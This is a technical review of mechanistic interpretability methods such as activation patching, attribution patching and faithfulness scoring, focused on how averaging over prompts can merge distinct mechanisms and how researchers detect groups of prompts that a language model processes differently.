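# Finding groups of prompts that a language model processes by different mechanisms

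## How researchers trace a model's computation, and where averaging over prompts enters

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability explain a trained neural network's behaviour by working out the calculations inside it. Much of their work on language models involves looking for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for a given behaviour, such as adding two numbers or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. To find one, they usually collect hundreds of prompts that call for the behaviour, estimate how much each connection matters on each prompt, average the estimates, and report one circuit for the whole set.

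Averaging over prompts is reasonable if the model handles all of them in the same way. If some prompts use a mechanism that the others do not, the average describes a mixture of mechanisms. Researchers have begun to develop ways of finding groups of prompts that the model handles differently, and most of these methods reuse the same few tools: patching, gradient-based scores, a measure called faithfulness, and graphs traced from single prompts.

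### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token that could come next, it outputs a number called a logit, which is higher for likelier tokens. Inside the model, each token position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream. This list starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence, and each layer adds to it.

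Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each token up to the current one and adds a transformed mix of their contents. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time, through thousands of small units called neurons, each of which outputs a single number. Because components only add, the residual stream at any point is exactly the sum of what earlier components put there. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to split an attention head's input into the contributions of individual earlier components.

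The same fact lets researchers draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge carries one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019 that is still the standard test subject, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in its graph. The number is large because each head has three separate inputs (two set its attention weights, and the third supplies the content it moves), and each input has an edge from every component in every earlier layer. Edges into heads make up 31,320 of the total.

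### The indirect object task

Much of what researchers know about circuits comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. The paper measures performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

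The first two names can come in either order. If A is the indirect object and B is the person who appears twice, the names in the sentence above, including the answer, follow the pattern ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary). If the sentence opened with "When John and Mary", the pattern would be BABA. The rule and the answer would stay the same, but the correct name would be in a different position, which affects the model's internal computation.

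Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect a repeated name, others turn attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The second group passes on both the repeated name's identity and its position, and the position had the greater effect. The circuit also includes heads that make the right answer less likely, which affects how circuits are scored.

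### Activation patching

To test whether an edge matters, researchers replace its value and measure how the answer changes. Replacing the value with zero is crude because the rest of the model may never receive a zero there in normal use. Activation patching instead uses the value from a second run on a counterfactual prompt, a minimally changed version of the original (some papers call it a corrupted prompt). For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". Neither Mary nor John is then repeated, and GPT-2 small's mean logit difference drops from 3.80 to 0.03.

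The procedure for one edge is as follows:

1. Run the counterfactual prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run the original prompt, but send the saved value along the chosen edge. Later components compute as usual from whatever reaches them.
3. Compare the logit difference with that of an undisturbed run.

For example, if the logit difference fell from 3.80 to 3.00, the edge contributed about 0.8 on that prompt. If the difference rose, the edge worked against the right answer.

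The choice of replacement value partly determines what the test measures. The Sally sentence has the same grammar as the John sentence, so patching does not disrupt the computation that predicts a name should come next. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a set of prompts has no single best circuit until researchers also specify how to switch components off.

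Patching also takes a lot of compute. Each edge needs its own run of the model on each prompt, so patching every edge in GPT-2 small on 200 prompts takes about 6.5 million runs. Using neurons as the nodes takes far more. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron nodes, across all token positions, for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

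### Cheaper estimates from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces all those runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, showed that two forward runs and one backward pass (the step that computes gradients) are enough to score every edge on a prompt. For an edge from component u to component v, the attribution score is

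score(u→v) = (z′ − z) · g

Here z is u's output on the original prompt, z′ is its output on the counterfactual prompt, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input, which measures how fast the loss changes as that input changes. If the loss is minus the logit difference, a positive score means the edge supports the right answer, and a negative score means it works against it.

The estimate treats the model as linear near the original prompt, which is often inaccurate. An attention weight already close to 1 hardly changes when its input shifts slightly, so the gradient and the score are both close to zero, even where swapping in the full counterfactual value would change the answer. In a small model that completes code documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between EAP scores and the results of actual patching (R² = 0.27).

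Hanna and colleagues proposed a repair, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It measures the gradient at several blends of the two prompts and uses the average:

score(u→v) = (z′ − z) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

The gradient gⱼ is computed at an input that lies j/k of the way from the counterfactual prompt to the original. With k = 1, the method is plain EAP. Five steps (k = 5) were enough. On all six main tasks, EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with actual patching scores, which was always higher than the correlation for EAP scores. Neither method accurately estimates the size of individual effects.

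### Faithfulness and overlap

Once the edges have scores, researchers keep the highest-ranked ones and check whether those are enough. They switch off everything outside the proposed circuit at once and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. This is the circuit's faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

In the formula, m is the logit difference averaged over test prompts, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every edge switched off. A circuit scores 1 if its average logit difference equals the full model's and 0 if it equals the empty circuit's. With the IOI values above, m(G) is 3.80 and m(∅) is 0.03, so a circuit with an average logit difference of 3.25 scores 3.22 / 3.77, or 0.85.

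f can fall below 0 or above 1. A circuit that omits the heads pushing against the right answer can favour that answer more strongly than the full model does, and a logit difference of 4.50 would give an f of 1.19. A circuit that keeps mostly such heads can favour the wrong name, and a logit difference of −0.50 would give −0.14. Whether a score above 1 is good depends on the purpose. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) separate two aims that earlier work had not distinguished: finding the parts that help, and finding every part with a strong effect in either direction. Understanding how the model works requires the second, for which a score close to 1 is better than a higher one.

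Researchers can also use faithfulness to judge how far to trust the gradient estimates. On IOI, Hanna and colleagues' EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores soon passed 0.8. On subject–verb agreement, EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, but EAP-IG did.

Researchers compare two circuits directly using Jaccard similarity, the size of two sets' intersection divided by the size of their union. Two circuits of 1,000 edges each that share 600 have a similarity of 600 / 1,400, or 0.43. This number doesn't measure how well one circuit performs the other's task. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a word's category with one for naming a country's capital, and found that their nodes had a similarity of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the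 capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

### Attribution graphs

A single attention head or MLP block can serve many unrelated behaviours, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work with smaller units called features. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks while keeping only a few of its own units, the features, active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a word or a topic. Replacing the MLP blocks with this network produces a replacement model.

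The replacement model on its own is a rough copy of the original. In a test on varied text, the best version for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The researchers therefore build a local version for each prompt they study, adding back the reconstruction errors as fixed terms and holding the attention weights at the values the original model computed. The local version's output matches the original's exactly on that prompt. Influence between features also becomes linear, so the weight of the edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activity times a fixed connection strength.

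The resulting attribution graph shows, for one prompt, the features that led to the output and how they influenced each other. Its nodes also include the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. They then group features with similar roles into supernodes. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The simplified graph for this prompt has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for each word's first letter, to the output.

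Such a graph doesn't show why each attention head attended where it did. Matching the original model's output also doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same, so Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by perturbing features in the original model. Each graph describes a single prompt, so it involves no averaging over prompts, but describing a behaviour requires combining many graphs.

### The averaging step

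Researchers who score edges usually average over prompts before they select a circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual workflow. Researchers score every edge on every prompt, average each edge's scores, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness (generally 0.8 or more). They report that set as the circuit for the task. Recent examples are the IOI experiments in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), which used EAP-IG on a pool of 100 ABBA and 100 BABA prompts.

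Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the averaged score as an estimate of a population mean. They found that an edge's effect varies widely between IOI prompts, even when they computed it by exact patching. The mean is a fair summary if that variation is noise around a single value, but it can mislead in two ways if the scores fall into groups. Both are easiest to show with invented numbers.

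Suppose that edge P helps on ABBA prompts and hurts on BABA prompts, while edge Q helps a little everywhere:

| Edge | ABBA 1 | ABBA 2 | BABA 1 | BABA 2 | Mean | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Q | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

P's effect is four times as large as Q's on every prompt, but its mean effect is zero, so it drops out of the circuit. Kramár and colleagues measured this cancellation as one minus the ratio of the absolute value of the summed effects to the sum of their absolute values. P scores 1 and Q scores 0. They report frequent cancellation across IOI prompts in models of several sizes, though their prompts all came from one sentence template and differed only in the names. So cancellation alone does not establish that a model has separate mechanisms; a component whose effect varies around zero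 also scores near 1. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) showed that an edge's scores can also cancel within a single prompt when a method sums them over token positions.

Both Syed and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, which keeps P in the circuit. The average still doesn't show how the prompts are grouped, because an edge that scored +2.0 on all four prompts would also average 2.0.

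Absolute values are no help at all with dilution. Let edge R matter a great deal on one prompt in ten, and edge S matter slightly on all ten:

| Edge | Prompts 1 to 9 | Prompt 10 | Mean | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.0 each | +3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| S | +0.5 each | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

S outranks R either way. If the cutoff falls between them, the circuit lacks the edge that prompt 10 depends on most.

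The faithfulness check may not reveal the loss, because it is also an average. A circuit that scores 1 on nine prompts and 0 on the tenth has an overall faithfulness of 0.9 (if the full model does equally well on all ten), well above the usual target. Faithfulness varies across prompts in real circuits too. Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, which had recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference on average. The share recovered was consistently higher for BABA prompts than for ABBA prompts, and on many single prompts it was far from 100%. Computing the percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave substantially higher figures than averaging the logit differences first. Rai and colleagues later mixed tasks on purpose and showed that one circuit can combine two mechanisms and remain faithful to both.

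Better circuit-finding methods will not necessarily fix this, and some could make it worse. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that filtering out components with unstable contributions was among the most effective techniques in a competition on locating circuits. Edge P's contribution is unstable in this sense, so such a filter could discard the edges that set one group of prompts apart.

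## What it means for a model to process two groups of prompts differently

A mechanistic subpopulation is a group of prompts within a larger set that the model processes by a mechanism the other prompts do not share. The definition depends on what it takes to share a mechanism, and researchers use at least three criteria, often without naming the one they have in mind:

- Components: different heads, MLP blocks or edges carry the computation in the two groups.
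- Transfer: a circuit found on one group is not faithful on the other.
- Algorithm: no single high-level description of the steps fits both groups.

### How the criteria come apart

In clear cases the criteria agree. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue that selects between them. Depending on the cue, the right answer is either copied from earlier in the text or taken from a memorised list, regardless of the earlier text. In six of the trained models, switching off components confirmed directly that the two rules relied on different parts. In these models, the circuits found for the two rules differed both in structure and in what they could do.

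In other cases only one criterion holds. Here are three invented models, one for each.

Suppose heads A and B both find the right name, and a later MLP block passes on whichever signal is stronger. On group 1, A's signal is 1.0 and B's is 0.9. On group 2 the values are reversed. Switching off A on group 1 lowers the output by 0.1, while switching off B changes nothing, so patching puts only A in the circuit for group 1 and, by the same logic, only B in the circuit for group 2. The two circuits contain different heads, but the heads do the same job, and each circuit still scores 0.9 on the other group.

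Suppose three heads copy the right name to the output, and the logit difference is the sum of their contributions. They contribute 80%, 10% and 10% of it on group 1, and 30%, 35% and 35% on group 2. A search that stops at a faithfulness of 0.8 keeps only the first head for group 1, and that circuit has a faithfulness of 0.3 on group 2. The circuit fails to transfer even though all three heads do the same thing on every prompt.

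Finally, two groups can share a circuit but differ in algorithm. Suppose head J sends a signal to head H, which avoids the repeated name and copies the other one. On group 1 the signal encodes which name was repeated, and on group 2 it encodes where that name first appeared. The circuit is J→H→output in both groups, and it transfers perfectly between them because keeping an edge keeps everything that travels along it. The difference appears if H processes a prompt that begins "When Mary and John" and repeats John, but receives the signal from one that begins "When John and Mary" and also repeats John. On group 1, H still avoids John, but on group 2 it avoids Mary, because that name comes first in the prompt it is processing.

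| Invented model | Components differ | Transfer fails | Algorithm differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads, stronger signal wins | yes | no | no |
| Three heads in changing proportions | no | yes | no |
| One head, two kinds of signal | no | no | yes |

A head H can also receive the same kind of signal from different components, for example from J on group 1 and from K on group 2. Comparing heads finds H in both circuits, and only comparing edges shows that K→H replaces J→H. Some evaluations can also hide this difference because they keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges.

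Researchers usually test whether a network follows an algorithm by swapping a signal between prompts, as in the last invented model. They first write the algorithm as a causal model, which is a short list of variables with a rule for computing each one. They then copy the internal state that supposedly stores a variable from one run into another. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and its accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts.

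### One circuit per group

The simplest description of a model with several mechanisms is a hard partition. It splits the set of prompts D into groups D₁, …, D_K, with each prompt in exactly one group, and gives each group its own circuit C_k. Rai and colleagues use this form. For each prompt x, they take the list s(x) of edge attribution scores. They cluster these lists with k-means, which assigns each list to the nearest of K centres, and treat the groups as hypotheses to test. If a hard partition is the right description and the mechanisms use different edges, the lists should form clusters with gaps between them.

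K-means returns K clusters whether or not there are gaps. A probabilistic mixture would be more informative:

p(s(x)) = π₁p₁(s(x)) + … + π_K p_K(s(x))

Here π_k is the share of prompts in group k, and p_k describes how scores vary within that group. The probability that prompt x belongs to group k is then π_k p_k(s(x)) / p(s(x)), so a prompt near a boundary has its probability split between groups. Researchers could test whether there are groups at all by comparing the fit for K = 1 with the fit for larger K. No published work seems to have fitted a full mixture of this kind to per-prompt attributions. Researchers have fitted mixtures to a model's outputs, but the weights in those mixtures describe how several mechanisms act on the same prompt, whereas the probabilities here describe uncertainty about which one mechanism acts.

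### Different algorithms for different inputs

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) divides inputs by algorithm instead of by circuit. Its method starts with causal models M¹, …, Mᵏ that have the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate variables, and splits the possible inputs into cells Δ₁, …, Δₖ. On an input in cell Δⱼ, the combined model computes the variables of Mʲ and leaves the other models' variables empty.

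Their main example is GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. One candidate algorithm computes X + Y and then adds Z, while another starts with Y + Z. A third, trivial candidate computes the total directly, and it fits perfectly because it specifies no intermediate steps. A combined model could use the first candidate when X is at most 3, the second when X is 4 to 6, and the trivial one otherwise.

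Pîslar and colleagues ran interchange interventions on pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs to find the cells. A greedy algorithm then collected the largest set of inputs on which some candidate reached a chosen accuracy, removed those inputs and repeated the search. The remaining inputs were assigned to the trivial model. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an earlier paper, looked for the largest set of examples on which every swap succeeds, so a single failure kept two examples apart. An adjustable threshold lets researchers trade accuracy against the share of inputs that a non-trivial algorithm covers.

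Combining algorithms increased coverage most when the required accuracy was highest. On a second task, with 64 true-or-false expressions, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs at perfect accuracy, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a required accuracy of 0.8, single algorithms already covered all of the inputs.

The cells may not correspond to mechanistic subpopulations, for two reasons. First, the greedy search picks inputs that the candidate fits, so some of the good fit within a cell comes from the selection. Second, the candidates describe stages of a calculation, measured at one layer (layer 7 for the addition task). If the network has added X and Y by layer 7 on one input but only by layer 8 on another, the two inputs can land in different cells even though the network performs the same steps on both.

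This form predicts sharp boundaries between groups, but the groups may not form separate clusters of attribution scores. A score measures only how much an edge mattered, so two algorithms that use the same edges to carry different information could produce a single cluster.

### Several mechanisms at once

A model may also run several mechanisms on every prompt and vary how much each one affects the answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied this in entity binding, which is keeping track of which things in a text belong together. For example, after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", the model should answer "Who loves pie?" with "Ann". Earlier work had explained this by a positional mechanism, in which the model works out that pie is in the second clause and retrieves the name from there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found two more mechanisms. A lexical mechanism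 looks up the entity bound to the word in the question, here "pie". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer, retrieved in an earlier step, that leads directly to the answer token.

In an ordinary prompt all three lead to the same answer, so the output doesn't show the mix. The researchers separated them with an interchange intervention. The original prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The second prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. At the point just before the model retrieves its answer, they copied the residual stream at the last token from the second run into the first. If the copied signal is a position (clause two), the answer should be "jam". If it is the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it is a pointer to "pie", the answer should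 be "pie".

With 20 clauses, the positional mechanism dominated at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where many of the remaining answers fell on neighbouring clauses. The researchers summarised the mix in a formula for the score Yᵢ of the entity in clause i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

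i_P, i_L and i_R are the indices of the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals select. N is a bell curve centred on i_P with width σ, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The width σ and the lexical and reflexive weights depend on the position.

They fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B's answers over all 8,000 combinations of the three indices, setting aside 30% for validation and testing. Its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's real output distributions, where 1 means identical. A purely positional account scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for a uniform guess. The mechanism that mattered most depended on which entity was the answer. When it was the first entity in its clause, dropping the reflexive term cut the similarity to 0.69, while dropping the lexical term had almost no effect (0.94). When it was the last, dropping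 the lexical term had the larger effect, with a similarity of 0.75 compared with 0.92 for dropping the reflexive term. The same pattern of mixing appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

The output can be written as a weighted sum w₁(x)m₁(x) + … + w_K(x)m_K(x), where m_k(x) is the contribution of mechanism k and w_k(x) is its weight on prompt x. A hard partition is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. If the weights change gradually with position, as they largely do here, attribution scores should form a continuum, and k-means would cut it at arbitrary points. Rai and colleagues' entity-binding circuits are consistent with this, since their overlap falls steadily as the queried positions move apart. Filler text also shifts the weights. The lexical mechanism weakened as Gur-Arieh and colleagues added more of it between the clauses.

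Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, fitted a similar mixture to a task in which a model must reuse the right pronoun for a person after a sentence about someone else. The mixture combines three mechanisms: retrieving the pronoun the text gave for the person's occupation, falling back on a stereotype about that occupation, and repeating the latest pronoun. It reached similarities of 0.915 to 0.995 across ten models. These scores are weaker evidence for three mechanisms than they appear, because a good fit is easier to get with only three pronouns to choose from, and because in one 32-billion-parameter model the first mechanism alone scored 0.980, against 0.991 for all three.

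The same study gives a real example of different algorithms running on shared components. Retrieving the stated pronoun and falling back on the stereotype use different information, but both seem to go through the same copying route. In most of the models tested, that route depends on a small set of attention heads. Attribution scores for heads might therefore fail to separate prompts where the model mainly retrieves the pronoun from prompts where it mainly falls back on the stereotype.

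### Weights split into parts

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into new parts, chosen so that each input needs only a few of them. The earlier descriptions instead use the model's existing components or start from algorithms that researchers propose. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, which also looks for parts that are simple and add up to the original weights. Each part was as large as the whole network, so the method took too much computation to use on anything but toy models.

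Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the parts much smaller. They write each weight matrix W as a sum

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

where V_c determines which inputs part c responds to and U_c determines what it writes. A small trained network predicts a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1 for each part on each input. During training, the method multiplies every part by a random number between g_c(x) and 1 and requires the output to stay the same, while a penalty pushes the importances towards 0. A part with an importance of 0 must therefore be removable, fully or partly, in any combination with other such parts. This matters for redundancy. If either of two parts can go but not both, they cannot both have an importance of 0.

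The 2025 version worked on toy models whose mechanisms were known in advance. Its successor, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the removals that do the most damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts remained in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them (2.1%) at each token position. With only the necessary parts switched on, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition withstood about 20 steps of the search for damaging removals but broke down completely by 160.

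Under this description, every part c defines a group of prompts, {x : g_c(x) > 0}. A prompt belongs to one group for each part it uses, so the groups overlap. A clustering that gives each prompt a single label would lose most of that structure, though it could still find sets of prompts on which many parts are active together.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

One behaviour can have many different circuits, even on the same prompts, which is a serious objection to the component criterion. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that do a task while every other edge is set to zero, and penalised reusing edges that an earlier search had selected. For IOI, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both gave the right name the higher logit on every test prompt. The two circuits shared 96 edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.04, which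 is close to chance. Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, when the searches differed only in their random starting points, still only 20 edges did.

Chen and colleagues explain that low-overlap circuits can exist because a model's output is roughly a sum of contributions from its edges. With tens of thousands of edges, a vast number of subsets add up to nearly the same total, and small differences in the total do not change which name the model predicts. They prove that such circuits must exist if the model is close enough to linear around the inputs being studied.

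Redundancy also occurs within single prompts. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons that could shift the model's preference to the intermediate answer ("Simba") when given their values from a simpler question, and then tested all 4,096 subsets of those neurons. The full set reversed the preference in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. Both subsets were found on the same prompt, so the difference between them cannot come from a difference between prompts.

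Finding a working circuit does not show that the full model relies on it, so low overlap between two circuits is not enough to establish two mechanisms. Chen and colleagues' smallest IOI circuit has three edges and is right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP block to a head in layer 10 and then to the output. No edge reaches the inputs that set the head's attention, so the circuit cannot select which name the head attends to, unlike Wang and colleagues' circuit. Wang and colleagues found that this head lowers the logit of names it attends to, so the small circuit may simply lower the logit of the name that occurs twice.

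Transfer is a more reliable test. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task with tokens from four frequency bands in the training data. They ran the circuit search three times per model for each band and for a control condition, producing 75 circuits. The circuits differed in structure from band to band, as they would if the model used different mechanisms. But edges specific to one band also helped on the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. Each model therefore probably has one copying mechanism, and the search finds different parts of it. The test could have missed very small differences, but the same methods detected the two rules in the cue task.

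For two groups i and j, the shortfall in transfer is

Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

where f(C, D) is the faithfulness of circuit C on prompts D. Rai and colleagues take a clear shortfall in both directions as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. They read a shortfall in one direction as a sign that one mechanism contains the other or that the two partly overlap. The invented model with three heads adds another possibility, the same heads in different proportions.

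The objection also applies to this criterion, because if group i has many valid circuits, the failure of one on group j does not show that the others would fail. Researchers therefore need to find several circuits per group and check that the shortfall between groups exceeds the shortfall between circuits from the same group. Two groups are good candidates for mechanistic subpopulations if their circuits pass this test in both directions. One of Chen and colleagues' own results suggests that ABBA and BABA prompts might pass. When they banned the three edges of the smallest circuit, no search on mixed IOI prompts reached 80% accuracy, but searches on ABBA or BABA prompts alone still found sparse circuits that worked.

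The result of a transfer test also depends on how researchers switch components off. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analytic choices of this kind and concluded that circuit-level evidence is not robust to reasonable changes in them, so the choices should at least be the same for both groups. Successful transfer can also mislead. Yavuz found 12 neurons whose removal lowered the model's margin for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27% on the original questions and 24% on new ones. But replacing the neurons' values with their values from other questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any answer, and there was no evidence that they carried information about the particular question.

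If circuits are made of whole edges, testing whether one group's circuit also works on the other group cannot detect two algorithms that send different signals along the same edges. Detecting them requires interchange interventions, which swap internal states between prompts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed every candidate explanation for networks small enough to allow it, and found that several algorithms could fit the same network. Finding a different algorithm that fits each group is therefore weak evidence that the model processes the groups differently, since a single algorithm might fit both. Stronger evidence would be a single causal model, matched to the same internal states in both groups, that predicts the effects of the swaps in only one.

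## Experiments that mix known groups of prompts

The easiest way to check whether a circuit search merges mechanisms is to run it on prompts whose groups are already known. Rai and colleagues first mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks and examined the single circuit the search found. They then split each task into variants that keep the same answer rule but differ in wording, length or vocabulary, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant works on another.

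### The tasks and models

The experiments use IOI and three other tasks. In entity binding, the model reads which item is in which box and then completes a sentence about one of the boxes. The arithmetic task is addition. In sequence completion, the model has to continue a repeating list of names, which it can do by finding where the latest names appeared before and copying what came next.

| Task | Example prompt | Answer | Change in the counterfactual prompt |
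|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | A new name replaces the second "John" |
| Entity binding | The coin is in box F, the map is in box K. Box F contains the | coin | The last sentence asks about a box that is not in the list |
| Arithmetic | 10 + 50 = | 60 | An unrelated sum replaces the original |
| Sequence completion | Tom Ann Paul Lucy Mark Tom Ann Paul Lucy Mark Tom Ann Paul Lucy | Mark | New names break the repeated pattern |

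The three models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each model, Rai and colleagues left out the tasks it did badly, because a circuit for them would explain little. GPT-2 small got none of the sums right and at most 55% of the entity-binding prompts, so they tested it only on IOI and sequence completion. Qwen got 29% of two-number sums right, so they tested it on the other three tasks. They tested Llama on all four.

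### One circuit for two tasks

For each pair of tasks, the researchers built three sets of 600 prompts: one from each task alone, and one with half from each. They scored the edges with EAP-IG, kept the top 5%, and measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task. These are the results for arithmetic and entity binding on Llama:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
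|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit matches the arithmetic circuit on arithmetic and beats the entity-binding circuit on entity binding. You couldn't tell from the mixed circuit's two scores that it covers two mechanisms.

This can happen because faithfulness only tests whether the edges in a circuit are enough to handle the prompts. If a circuit contains the edges for both tasks, the model can use the ones it needs for each prompt, and the others may do little harm. Even the full model has a faithfulness of 1 on every task, by definition. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the circuit handles all the prompts in the same way.

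The researchers also checked which of the mixed circuit's edges appeared in the single-task circuits. For arithmetic and entity binding, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit kept 43% of the arithmetic circuit's edges, yet it lost no faithfulness on arithmetic. A circuit with 5% of the model's edges is evidently large enough to include a second mechanism.

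Across all task pairs, models, scoring methods and mixing proportions, 88% to 99% of a mixed circuit's edges belonged to at least one of the two single-task circuits. Rai and colleagues take this as evidence that the mixed circuit combines two mechanisms instead of capturing a single shared one, but averaging would produce a high figure anyway. An edge's score on the mixture is roughly the mean of its average scores on the two tasks, so an edge that ranks low on both will rarely rank high on the mixture. The better evidence for two mechanisms is that the single-task circuits fail on each other's tasks.

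That evidence is stronger for some pairs than for others. The researchers ran EAP-IG on ten combinations of model and task pair, which gave 20 scores for a single-task circuit tested on the other task. Thirteen were below 0.30, but the rest ranged up to 0.55. The mixed circuits scored at least 0.46 on both of their tasks in all ten combinations. In GPT-2 small, one of the clearest cases, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequence completion, and the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both. Patching every edge individually, which was feasible only for this model and pair, gave the same pattern.

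Plain EAP reproduced the effect in seven of nine combinations, and both exceptions were on Llama. One exception mixed IOI with entity binding, where the single-task circuits already worked partly on each other's tasks (0.49 and 0.29), so there was little separation to begin with. The other mixed arithmetic with entity binding. The mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, even though it contained 73% of the entity-binding circuit's edges. A circuit can therefore contain most of the edges found for a task and still not perform it.

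The mixture can be unbalanced. The researchers varied the proportions in steps of 10%, and on Llama with EAP-IG the mixed circuits were about as faithful as the single-task circuits at most proportions. On GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the IOI circuit's faithfulness on IOI when IOI made up 30% of the prompts, and matched it at 40%. A mixed circuit may therefore miss part of a mechanism that only a small share of the prompts use, as in the earlier example of dilution.

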